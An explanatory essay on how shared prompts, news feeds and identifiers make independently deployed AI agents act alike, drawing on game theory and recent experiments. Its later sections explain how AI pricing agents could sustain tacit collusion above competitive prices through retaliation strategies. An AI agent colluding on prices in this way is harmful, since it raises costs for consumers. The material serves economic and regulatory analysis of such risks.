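# Shared context as a coordination device among independently deployed AI agents

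## What is shared context, and how could it coordinate agents that never communicate?

Shared context is any input that reaches several separately run AI agents in the same form. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that makes some decision for a firm or a person, such as what price to post, which applicants to interview or when to sell a share. Two rival firms that never communicate may still run agents that read the same instructions, market report and news. Economists and regulators want to know whether shared context makes the agents act alike, and whether acting alike can have the same effect as an agreement between the firms.

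Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI might encourage herding in financial markets because traders would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark as a reason to study how AI agents coordinate. Gensler grouped the two sources together, but only the text and numbers that a data aggregator supplies for a system to read are shared context. The base model is the trained system itself.

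### What an agent reads before it acts

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model carries nothing over from other conversations unless somebody puts it into the text, so an agent's assessment of today's market depends on its training and the current text. For a pricing agent, that text typically opens with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. It may then include a table of past prices and sales, passages from a retrieval corpus (the collection of documents that the agent searches before it answers), web search results, and the request itself.

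Agents whose operators have never met can share any of these parts. A vendor may ship its product with a default system prompt, and every customer who leaves it unchanged runs on the same instructions. Agents that search the same retrieval corpus with similar questions get back similar passages. Subscribers to a news wire or price feed receive the same headlines and figures at almost the same moment. Agents that consult shared records, such as a public register or a marketplace's list of past sales, read the same history. Agents also read prices and market commentary that other agents have posted, even though none of them sent another a message.

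Ballestero and colleagues have a notation that keeps the model and the context apart. They treat an agent as an algorithm A that turns an input m into a probability distribution over actions. The agreement rate between two agents is then the chance that independent draws from their two distributions coincide:

agreement rate = Σ A(m)(a) × A′(m′)(a), summed over all actions a

Two agents share a model when A = A′ and share context when m = m′. The model determines how an agent interprets its context. Firms can share either without the other. Two copies of one model may act differently when given different client files, and two unrelated models may both sell after reading the same headline.

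A common input can by itself make agents' choices match more often. Suppose a morning bulletin is cheerful half the time and gloomy half the time, and each of two agents raises its price with probability 0.9 after a cheerful bulletin and 0.1 after a gloomy one. Each agent then raises its price on half of all mornings. Agents that chose independently at that rate would match half the time. These two match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even though they make separate random draws each morning. The extra 32 percentage points come from the bulletin. Neither agent considers the other, and so far this is only correlated behaviour, meaning that the choices match more often than independent choices at the same rates would.

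### Equilibrium, with and without a signal

Matching becomes coordination only when each agent has a reason to fit its choice to the other's. Game theory usually describes such reasons with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If the players randomise, they do so independently.

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one players should choose. In 1960, Thomas Schelling proposed that players can coordinate without communicating by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. Two people who must meet in Paris but haven't arranged where may both think of the Eiffel Tower. In another of Schelling's examples, two players win a prize if both name heads or both name tails. The payoffs are the same for both sides of the coin, so players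 who ignored the names could only pick at random and would match half the time. Most people say heads, so they match much more often. They coordinate using only the names, which suggests that agents whose inputs consist of text might be able to do the same.

Correlated equilibrium is Robert Aumann's idea, from 1974. Let a chance device draw a combination of actions and tell each player only that player's own part. The device gives a correlated equilibrium if every player wants to follow the recommendation, given that the others follow theirs. In symbols, if p is the probability of each combination and u is player i's payoff, then for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

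Σ p(a, others) × [u(a, others) − u(b, others)] ≥ 0, summed over what the others may have been told

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each can yield or dare. Two firms deciding whether to expand into a town with room for only one face much the same choice. The row player's payoff is listed first.

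| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomness, in which one driver dares and the other yields. It also has a mixed one. If the other driver yields with probability q, a driver's expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) from yielding and 7q from daring. The two are equal at q = 2/3, where each driver's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67, and the drivers crash one time in nine.

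Suppose both drivers see the same coin flip. On heads the row player dares and the column player yields, and on tails they swap. Both will comply, because the one who is to dare gets 7 and would get 6 by yielding, and the one who is to yield gets 2 and would get 0 by daring. Each driver's expected payoff is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. This is slightly less than in the mixed equilibrium because the coin prevents not only crashes but also mutual yielding, which has the largest total payoff and happens four times in nine when the drivers mix independently.

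Private signals do better than public ones. Suppose a third party draws one of three cards at random, marked (yield, yield), (dare, yield) and (yield, dare), and privately tells each driver only that driver's move.

A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so daring pays 7 and yielding pays 6. A driver who hears "yield" cannot tell which of two cards is on the table, so the other is equally likely to yield or to dare. Yielding then pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and daring pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow the instruction they hear, and each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

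Each driver must hear only their own instruction. If the whole card were read aloud, a driver who learned that both were told to yield would dare instead, for 7 rather than 6. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, state the general principle that a signal everyone sees identically can only randomize among existing Nash equilibria, while imperfectly correlated signals may support other equilibria. In Chicken, no public signal can raise the drivers' combined payoff above 28/3 (about 9.33), but the private instructions raise it to 10.

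No signal, public or private, can get self-interested players to choose an action when another is always better for them. Aumann's other example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average, more than mutual cooperation, but the player told to cooperate would always do better by defecting. A seller who gains by undercutting a rival in a one-off sale is in the same position, whatever both sellers have read. This argument does not cover repeated competition, which is a different game.

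Aumann's main theorem implies that nobody has to build the device. If the players start from the same prior beliefs and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what that player knows, their play already forms a correlated equilibrium, with whatever information they hold serving as the signal. Those are strong assumptions. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, report that the vast majority of laboratory subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to say why. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, loosen the condition for obedience because neither people nor AI models satisfy it exactly. They collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six OpenAI models.

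### Identical text is a public signal

When two agents receive the same text, both can see all of it. The text is therefore a public signal, like the coin that both drivers watch, rather than a private one, like the whispered cards. By Maskin and Tirole's principle, identical text can help agents settle on one of the equilibria already open to them, but in a single round it cannot give them new ones.

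The coin coordinates the drivers only if each knows which driver he is. Two copies of one deterministic model given identical text will both yield or both dare, however the text is worded. Ballestero and colleagues prove more generally that users who deploy the same deterministic algorithm on the same input get the best possible payoff in a game that rewards matching and the worst possible in a game that rewards differing. With five options, a player who picks uniformly at random has a four-in-five chance of differing from the other player, whatever the other picks, while the deterministic copies never differ.

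Randomness helps only partly. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, discuss a puzzle with the same structure, about a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he must use the same probabilities at both, with an independent draw each time. His best strategy is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an average of 4/3. Similarly, two runs of one model on one prompt can end up in different roles by chance but cannot reliably plan to.

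Breaking the tie requires some difference between the agents, but a tiny one is enough. Suppose a default prompt contained the rule that the firm whose name comes earlier in the alphabet expands this year. Two agents could follow it perfectly if each one's context included its own firm's name. Retrieval can also supply differences. If a search returns overlapping but not identical passages to two agents, their signals are imperfectly correlated, which is the condition under which Aumann's better outcomes become possible. However, it would take some luck for accidental overlap to have the pattern of the three cards.

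Matching can also cost the firms themselves money. Ballestero and colleagues describe two employers whose agents screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can concentrate on either CVs or cover letters, and the two are equally informative. If one agent concentrates on CVs and the other on cover letters, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both concentrate on the same documents, they make the same mistakes and the share falls to 69%.

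If the two copies playing Chicken both happen to yield, each earns 6, and their total of 12 is more than the two drivers earn together in any of the equilibria above. This is not an equilibrium, because an operator who reprogrammed one agent to dare would earn 7. The agents' choices match because they are built alike and interpret context alike, so their behaviour is correlated and benefits their owners even though neither agent is responding to the other.

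### Signals that matter only because others heed them

A signal need not carry any information about the business at hand. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) call a random event extrinsic, or a sunspot, if it does not affect an economy's fundamentals, which are people's tastes, their resources and the available technology. Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that the term is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who seriously tried to trace the business cycle to spots on the sun. Sunspots "matter" when anyone's consumption depends on them.

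Cass and Shell prove that sunspots cannot matter in an economy where everyone shares the same beliefs and can trade beforehand in a complete set of markets. They also prove that sunspots can matter when some people cannot take part in the early trading, for instance because they are not yet born. Shell adds that markets with imperfect competition are highly prone to sunspot effects. Most worries about AI pricing concern such markets. A bank run is the familiar example of a sunspot effect. Depositors withdraw when they expect others to withdraw, and any conspicuous event can set off that expectation. A headline with no bearing on costs or demand would be a sunspot for AI agents if each acted on it because the others were going to.

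*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence of this kind of coordination under controlled conditions. Five buyers and five sellers traded two units each. Each buyer had a high and a low set of values, and each seller had a high and a low set of costs. The high sets applied at prices of 150 or above, and the low sets below that. Either a high or a low price could therefore be self-fulfilling. Before each trading period, the experimenters publicly tossed a coin to decide whether to announce "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". All the traders knew that the coin toss determined the forecast.

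Traders followed the coin every time in a call market, which collects all bids and offers and then sets a single price. They followed it only occasionally in a double auction, where they could watch bids and offers arrive. Duffy and Fisher think traders used the visible orders to push the price towards the level they preferred. These preferences conflicted, because on each side of the market two of the five traders did better at the high price, two did better at the low one, and one did equally well at both. When the experimenters changed the announcements to "sunshine" and "rain", the effect disappeared even in the call market.

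A sunspot therefore seems to coordinate agents only when they all interpret it the same way and have little better information to act on. Language models plausibly meet the first condition, since their developers train them on much the same text, and separate runs of a model agree more often than people do. Whether they meet the second depends on the market, since an agent that sees its rivals' prices minute by minute can respond to more than the headline. The traders in this experiment were human, though, so extending the result to AI agents is conjecture until someone tests it.

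### Correlation, coordination and collusion

Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and both managers read the same trade bulletin every morning. One day it reports that wholesale petrol has gone up, and both raise their prices by lunchtime. This is correlation, because each manager would have done the same if the other station had been shut.

Both stations also show the same single grade of fuel on the big roadside sign, always the one the bulletin lists first. Drivers compare the signs, so a station that showed a different grade would lose some customers. Here the managers are coordinating, because each gains from matching the other and would switch grades if the other did. Drivers probably benefit from this.

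Now suppose the bulletin starts to print a "typical pump price" several pence above the competitive price, which is the price at which neither station would gain in a single round by changing its own. Both managers post the typical price. Either could win customers by charging a penny less, but neither does, because the other station would cut its price the next day. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high through their responses to each other, without an agreement. If the managers had settled the price by telephone, there would also be an agreement. Whether the law forbids tacit collusion is a separate question from whether it hurts drivers.

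A passing motorist sees two matching signs in every case. To tell the cases apart, the motorist would have to know what the first manager would do if the second stopped reading the bulletin. After the wholesale increase, the first manager would do nothing different. With the grade on the sign, the manager would follow whatever the other station displayed. With the typical pump price, the manager would probably abandon it within the week.

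## Do separate agents given the same input make the same choice?

Two runs of one language model on the same prompt often give the same answer, far more often than two people do. Ballestero and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with twelve open questions, which asked for things such as any city, colour, disease, month, positive number or letter of the alphabet. They put each question to 16 models in three versions, 50 times per version, for a total of 28,800 answers. No run had access to another's output. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, each of whom answered all twelve questions in one version.

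In the picking version, participants could give any valid answer. In the coordination version, they earned a reward only by giving the same answer as another participant of their own type, human or model. In the divergence version, they earned it only by giving a different answer. People could win a $1 bonus, while the models were only told in their prompt that there would be a reward.

The measure of success is the agreement rate, the chance that two separate answers match. Suppose a model outputs Paris 70% of the time, Tokyo 20% and London 10%. Two copies of it give the same answer 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of the time. If a second model has the percentages for Paris and Tokyo swapped, its answer matches the first model's only 29% of the time. Copies of a deterministic model, the extreme case from the previous section, always give the same answer to the same input.

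The models in the experiment were not deterministic, but they leaned the same way. These are the average agreement rates over the twelve questions:

| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

In the picking version, participants had no reason to match. Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in their choices primary algorithmic monoculture, after the general term for many decision makers relying on the same or very similar algorithms. When rewards are added, both people and models make their choices more or less alike, as the rewards favor. This adjustment is strategic algorithmic monoculture, a simple form of coordination.

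The models' answers also changed when they were rewarded for matching. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their picks but 78.8% of their answers in the coordination version. The letter e, the most common in English text, was only the fifth most popular pick but made up half of the coordination answers. So the models switched from their favourites to an option that stands out, much as Schelling's players did with heads.

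The models varied widely around these averages. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time when simply picking, 85% when rewarded for matching and 12% when rewarded for differing. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, agreed 92% or 93% of the time whatever the reward. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when rewarded for matching (79%) than when simply picking (89%). In all three versions, copies of each of the 16 models agreed more often than people did.

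The prompts with rewards included an instruction to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not, which makes the versions harder to compare. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt and reran it on the 14 models that were still available, self-agreement fell from 57% to 45%. Rewarding a match therefore probably has a larger effect than the table shows.

### Why copies find it hard to differ

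Copies of the same model match easily, but their similarity makes it harder for them to differ when differing is rewarded. Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to reduce this similarity. One was changing the temperature, a setting that makes the random choice of each text fragment more or less varied. Copies agreed less in all three versions at the highest temperature each model allowed, and more at the lowest. Even at these extremes, people remained better at differing and worse at matching than the copies.

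The experimenters gave each run one of 50 personas, each with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of a human participant. This moved the models' behaviour closer to that of people, but copies with different personas still gave the same answer too often when the task rewarded different answers. For pairs of different models, personas didn't help them give different answers and made them worse at matching. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy of itself lowered unwanted agreement by only two percentage points.

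Agreement fell more when the experimenters asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one from the list at random. Copies that both did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the ordinary divergence version. When only one copy used the list, agreement dropped to 4%, the human level. The models evidently had plenty of answers available. Their written reasoning in the divergence version was mostly about finding an obscure answer, which is sensible for one player, but two copies that search for obscurity in the same way may well choose the same answer.

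Without help, the copies can't choose at random reliably. If they could, none of this would matter much. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol and pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70% of the time, server B 30%, and the other two almost never. At these rates, two copies would inspect the same server 58% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose evenly. An attacker who had watched the patrol could hit the least guarded server and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a patrol that chose evenly.

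The software that picks each fragment of text draws at random, but the model gives it the wrong probabilities. When asked for a random digit, the reasoning version of the openly available model OLMo 3 put 69% of its probability on 3. The base version, which skips the later stages of training, put between 6% and 14% on each digit. Gu and colleagues suggest that this later training may make the problem much worse. Changing the temperature or the length of the reasoning did not fix it. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time they asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

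The models' reasoning often describes the required distribution correctly, and the strongest models can turn a random number supplied by someone else into a draw from it, but they lack their own source of randomness. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) found the same weakness across 448 sampling problems, using a statistical test to compare 100 answers per problem with the true distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%. Reasoning raised scores somewhat.

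Poor randomization is only part of the explanation. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let models state the probability of playing each action, so the models did not have to make a random draw themselves. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They then scored the pair's expected joint payoff on a scale where +1 is the best possible outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the payoff in the least rewarding symmetric Nash equilibrium. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several small open models, including three versions of Gemma, scored below −0.5. Dividing probability evenly between the actions would have kept them near zero, so both copies must have put much of their probability on the same action.

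Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better and beat the Nash benchmark in nearly every kind of two-player game, including Chicken. How they broke the tie is unclear. The experimenters ran the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the prompts disclosed this, that tiny difference would be enough to break the tie. But Sinishaw and colleagues also write that the agents had no player index to go by. With teams of two or three agents on each side and three actions to choose from, nearly all of the open models fell below the benchmark in nearly every game. The experimenters left the commercial models out of that part because of cost. Copies of the same model therefore often fail to choose differently, but not always, and the newer commercial models may have partly overcome this problem in two-player games.

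### What stands out to people and to models

Ballestero and colleagues asked open questions, so a model could give any answer. When the options are fixed, people sometimes match each other better than models do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reused 28 multiple-choice questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either picked an option they liked, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as the partner.

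The main comparison pools seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models agreed more than people did when asked to pick an option without trying to match. When the task was to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida, which Aharon and colleagues attributed to its fame as a holiday destination, while the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first.

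Agents can coordinate by taking the first option if they all see the same list. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options between runs, so this rule led to different answers in different runs. When agents share a context, the order of a list is part of that context. Two shopping agents that both favour the first item will match when a supplier sends them the same ranked list, but may choose differently if the supplier shuffles it for each agent.

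OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, but the higher settings did not clearly improve matching and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option anyway. A short addition to the prompt, which described both players as people from Nottingham and asked for a choice on that basis, worked better. With it, the pooled models matched or surpassed the human scores, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night on the question about days. The cultural prompt failed on the question about places, but when a different prompt recommended choosing the odd one out, almost every run chose Ontario, the only option in Canada.

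The human advantage on the Nottingham questions also depends on pooling models from different families. Aharon and colleagues multiply the agreement rate by the number of options, so that picking at random scores about 1. People trying to match scored 2.18 on these questions. Three Llama models from Meta, pooled only with one another, scored 2.50, and two Qwen models from Alibaba scored 2.14. So models of the same family can favor the same options even where people favor others, and firms that all deploy one family would not need their agents to understand Nottingham as long as the agents make the same choices.

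### Shared mistakes

Agreement is hard to interpret when a question has a right answer, because two accurate models will often agree without influencing each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

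Some of these shared errors may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors than others did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. A firm that picks a different supplier so that its agents choose differently from other firms' agents may get less variety than it expects, and even less as models improve.

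Kim and colleagues worked out what this could mean for job applicants by imagining up to 20 firms that use the same job description and each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model instead, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt a poor fit for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap. The firms agree because their models are alike, not because the set-up rewards agreement.

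### When an identifier becomes a decision rule

Two agents can agree often without their choices being correlated. Two shops that each open on 95 days in 100 will both be open on most days even if their owners decide independently. Two copies of a model likewise agree often on a fixed question because both have the same most likely answer. To test whether a shared input makes their choices correlated, an experimenter has to vary the input and compare the agreement rate with the rate expected from independent choices with the same answer frequencies.

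*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this question with input that should not affect the choice. Each agent in a group decided whether to join an activity. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f is the fraction that joined and q is a target. The agents could not communicate, and all of them aimed to keep the loss low. The prompt did not ask for random choices. It included a subject line unrelated to the task and, in most conditions, a random number identifying the agent.

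Take four agents and a target of one third. If each joins independently with probability 1/3, the average fraction is on target and the expected loss is just the variance of the fraction:

(1/3 × 2/3) / 4 = 1/18 ≈ 0.056

Now suppose the choices are perfectly correlated, so that all four join with probability 1/3 and otherwise nobody does. The loss is (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9 when all join and (0 − 1/3)² = 1/9 when nobody does. On average it is

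1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9 ≈ 0.222

which is four times as large. If nobody ever joins, the loss is 1/9, or 0.111. A group whose members all copy one well-calibrated coin thus does worse than a group that never tries. Yet each member joins exactly a third of the time, and a test of any one agent would find nothing wrong. The best possible result, with exactly one agent joining, is a loss of about 0.007, but the agents would need some way to settle who that is.

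Ezaki and colleagues first tested single agents with 64 different identifiers. With reasoning switched on, the identifier influenced the decisions of all six models. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models mostly behaved as if they treated the identifier as a fraction of the largest possible value and joined when that fraction was below the target. The identifiers were 32-digit hexadecimal numbers, in which the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. An identifier beginning with 3 is about 3/16 to 4/16 of the maximum, so at a target of one third the agent would usually join. One beginning with c is at least 12/16 of the maximum, so the agent would usually stay out. GPT-5.4 mini tended instead to join when the identifier was divisible by three. Ezaki and colleagues also tested three of the models with reasoning switched off, and in that setting they followed neither rule.

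This workaround is useful for a single agent that has trouble choosing at random. In groups of four where every agent had its own identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses of 0.041 to 0.051, slightly better than independent draws. When Ezaki and colleagues gave all four agents the same identifier, the loss rose to 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, close to the 0.222 expected from perfectly correlated choices. Of the 64 groups tested for each model with a shared identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices at the same rates.

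This correlation hurt the agents, which shared a goal and were worse at reaching it when they shared an identifier. Identical prompts alone did little to GPT-6 Sol. When the prompts were identical within each group but contained no identifier, 39% of groups were unanimous, not far from the 33% expected if the agents chose independently. The correlation arose when the prompt contained something the model could convert into a decision. GPT-6 Luna, which followed its rules less strictly, had only 33% unanimous groups with a shared identifier.

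Identifiers can also cause trouble when every agent has a different one. A common type, UUIDv7, begins with the time of its creation, so identifiers created at the same moment start with the same digits. In 2026, the value of those digits is about 1/157 of the maximum, which put every agent in a group far below the threshold of one third. GPT-6 Sol joined in 95% of cases and Gemini in 93%, and losses reached 0.385 and 0.368 respectively. The main problem here is a bias toward joining, rather than choices that vary together from group to group.

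Ezaki and colleagues varied the date to check that it was responsible, using identifiers from 2016, 2026 and 2036 with targets between 1/220 and 1/120. Given the identifiers as plain digits, GPT-6 Sol joined 95% of the time when the date put the identifier below the target and 0.5% of the time when it did not. Gemini's pattern was weaker, at 41% and 0%.

The name of the field also made a difference. When the prompt presented the shared number as a record's identifier instead of the agent's own, the loss for GPT-6 Sol was 0.149, and Gemini mostly stopped joining. When each agent saw both its own identifier and a shared record identifier, it relied on its own, and losses stayed near those of the groups with private identifiers. This matters for firms' agents because their contexts usually contain both shared and unshared material.

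Telling agents to choose independently reduced the effect of a shared identifier but did not remove it. Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent to join with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. Sharing an identifier then raised the loss by 0.12 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, compared with 0.17 for both without the sentence. Overall, 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were unanimous, against an expected 18% and 40%. With the same sentence but no identifier, GPT-6 Sol joined 3% of the time and Gemini never did. The models had been using the identifier to randomize their choices, and could not follow the instruction without it.

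Giving each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 in its prompt worked perfectly in this task. In all 768 answers, agents from all three models joined if and only if their number was below one third. Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 did not work as a way to assign roles. GPT-6 Sol's agent 1 joined in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in all of them and agent 4 in 34%. However, the prompt had not told the agents how large the group was.

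Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions in advance across all their tests, and 21 failed, so a threshold rule cannot be relied on to predict every model's quirks. The central result is more reliable, since the loss again rose by 0.17 for both models in a repeat of the shared-identifier test with the original prompts.

### Stakes, long tasks and mixed groups

In nearly all of these experiments, each agent answers only once. An agent that runs for weeks could notice that it keeps making the same choice as many others and change its behavior. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a small pilot in which eleven agents chose between two sides for 100 rounds. In each round, agents on the less crowded side gained a point and the rest lost one. The agents could see the last three winning sides and their own recent results. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the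 weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A single agent with the stronger model scored 0.11 points a round more than the rest, a difference within the noise. With two or three such agents, the advantage disappeared. With six, the agents with the stronger model scored 0.33 points a round less than the others. Their choices had a correlation of about 0.25, while those of the weaker model hardly correlated at all. When all eleven agents ran on the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points a round, compared with about 0.25 for eleven people tossing coins. The copies evidently did not learn from the history of results to spread out, although with one to three runs per condition the exact figures could easily change. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) likewise found that model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple baselines.

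A private random number had much less effect here than in the joining task. It lowered the correlation in two of the three group sizes where Chong and colleagues could measure it, but it did not restore the stronger model's advantage. Only 58% of that model's choices fitted the obvious rule of taking side A when the number was below one half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random numbers seem to help when the agent already has a rule for using them. Ezaki and colleagues' agents had a target of one third, but this prompt named no probability to compare the number with and said that agents could ignore the number, which probably explains the weaker effect.

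A hundred rounds of a two-sided game is still much simpler than the work of a commercial agent, which may read thousands of pages, call other software and build on its own earlier steps. These experiments cannot show whether small early differences between two such agents would grow until the agents had little in common, or whether the documents they share would repeatedly reduce those differences.

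The stakes were also tiny. People played for a dollar, and the models played for a reward that existed only in the prompt. Operators with real money at risk would presumably test their agents and rewrite prompts that performed badly, particularly where matching costs them money. They would have much less reason to change prompts where matching is profitable, so their changes would probably reduce the failures in divergence games more than the successes in coordination games.

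For anyone applying this evidence to a market, the largest gap is how groups of different models behave, since rivals may well choose different suppliers. When differing was rewarded, Ballestero and colleagues' pairs of different models agreed 8% of the time, compared with 27% for pairs of copies. Ezaki and colleagues, by contrast, found high agreement between different models. They showed the same 64 identifiers separately to GPT-6 Sol and the two Gemini models, and the decisions of models from the two companies agreed in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected from independent choices. They did not test the models together in one group.

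## Can a common signal hold prices up between rational sellers?

A common signal cannot hold prices up in a single round of ordinary price competition. Two sellers who each maximise profit, and know this about each other, will charge the competitive price whatever they have both read. If they compete repeatedly, they can keep prices higher by threatening to retaliate against undercutting, and a common signal can help them do so. Even without such threats, sellers can earn more than competition would allow if their separate learning algorithms mislead one another or if they buy their algorithm from the same developer.

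### One round

Suppose two sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 per unit to make. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 10 − 2p + q units. Its profit is (p − 1)(10 − 2p + q), which is largest when

p = 3 + q/4

Only when both sellers charge 4 is each charging its best price given the other's, and each then earns 18. If they could bind themselves to a common price, they would choose 5.5 and earn 20.25 each. But if one seller charges 5.5, the other does best by charging 4.375, which earns it 22.78 and leaves the first with 15.19.

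A common signal cannot hold prices above 4 in this game. The game is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because no single price is always best and a seller's best price rises with its rival's. Suppose a device recommends a price to each seller, publicly or privately, and let H be the highest price it ever recommends. A seller told to charge H knows that its rival will charge at most H, so its own best price is at most 3 + H/4. It will obey only if H is no higher than that, which means that H is at most 4. The same reasoning shows that the lowest recommendation is at least 4. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both sellers to charge 4 every time.

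The sellers could also arrive at a price of 4 by reasoning alone. If prices can lie anywhere from 1 to 10, a rational seller considers only those between 3.25 and 5.5, since every other price does worse than some price in that range, whatever the rival charges. The rival can work this out and so considers only prices between 3.81 and 4.375. At the next step the range is 3.95 to 4.09, and it keeps shrinking towards 4.

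*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves this for a broad class of games in which a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. In these games, the players' highest choices that survive this elimination together form a Nash equilibrium, as do their lowest. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes, only that equilibrium survives, so no signal can produce any other outcome. Pricing games have only one such equilibrium if the products are substitutes, unit costs are constant and demand takes one of several standard forms, including the linear form used here.

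With other forms of demand there may be several equilibria, and sellers could use a public signal to settle on one. Milgrom and Roberts show that all the sellers would prefer the one with the highest prices. A signal can also contain real news, like the bulletin about wholesale petrol. If both sellers learn that the constant in their demand function has risen from 10 to 13, the competitive price rises from 4 to 5.

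### Repeated competition

Sellers that compete repeatedly can base their prices on each other's past behaviour. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple strategy of this kind for demand of the same form. Each seller charges a target price until either departs from it, after which both charge the competitive price of 4 permanently. The threat is credible because 4 is the best reply to a rival that charges 4.

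Whether it is strong enough depends on the sellers' patience. Let δ, the discount factor, be what one unit of profit in the next round is worth to a seller now. Charging 5.5 forever is worth 20.25/(1 − δ). A seller that cheats earns 22.78 once and 18 in every later round. It prefers not to cheat if

20.25/(1 − δ) ≥ 22.78 + 18δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (22.78 − 20.25)/(22.78 − 18) ≈ 0.53

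The numerator is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is a cheat's profit minus the competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues allow a cheat to charge only the competitive price. Here, that would earn the cheat 22.5 and lower the threshold to 0.50.

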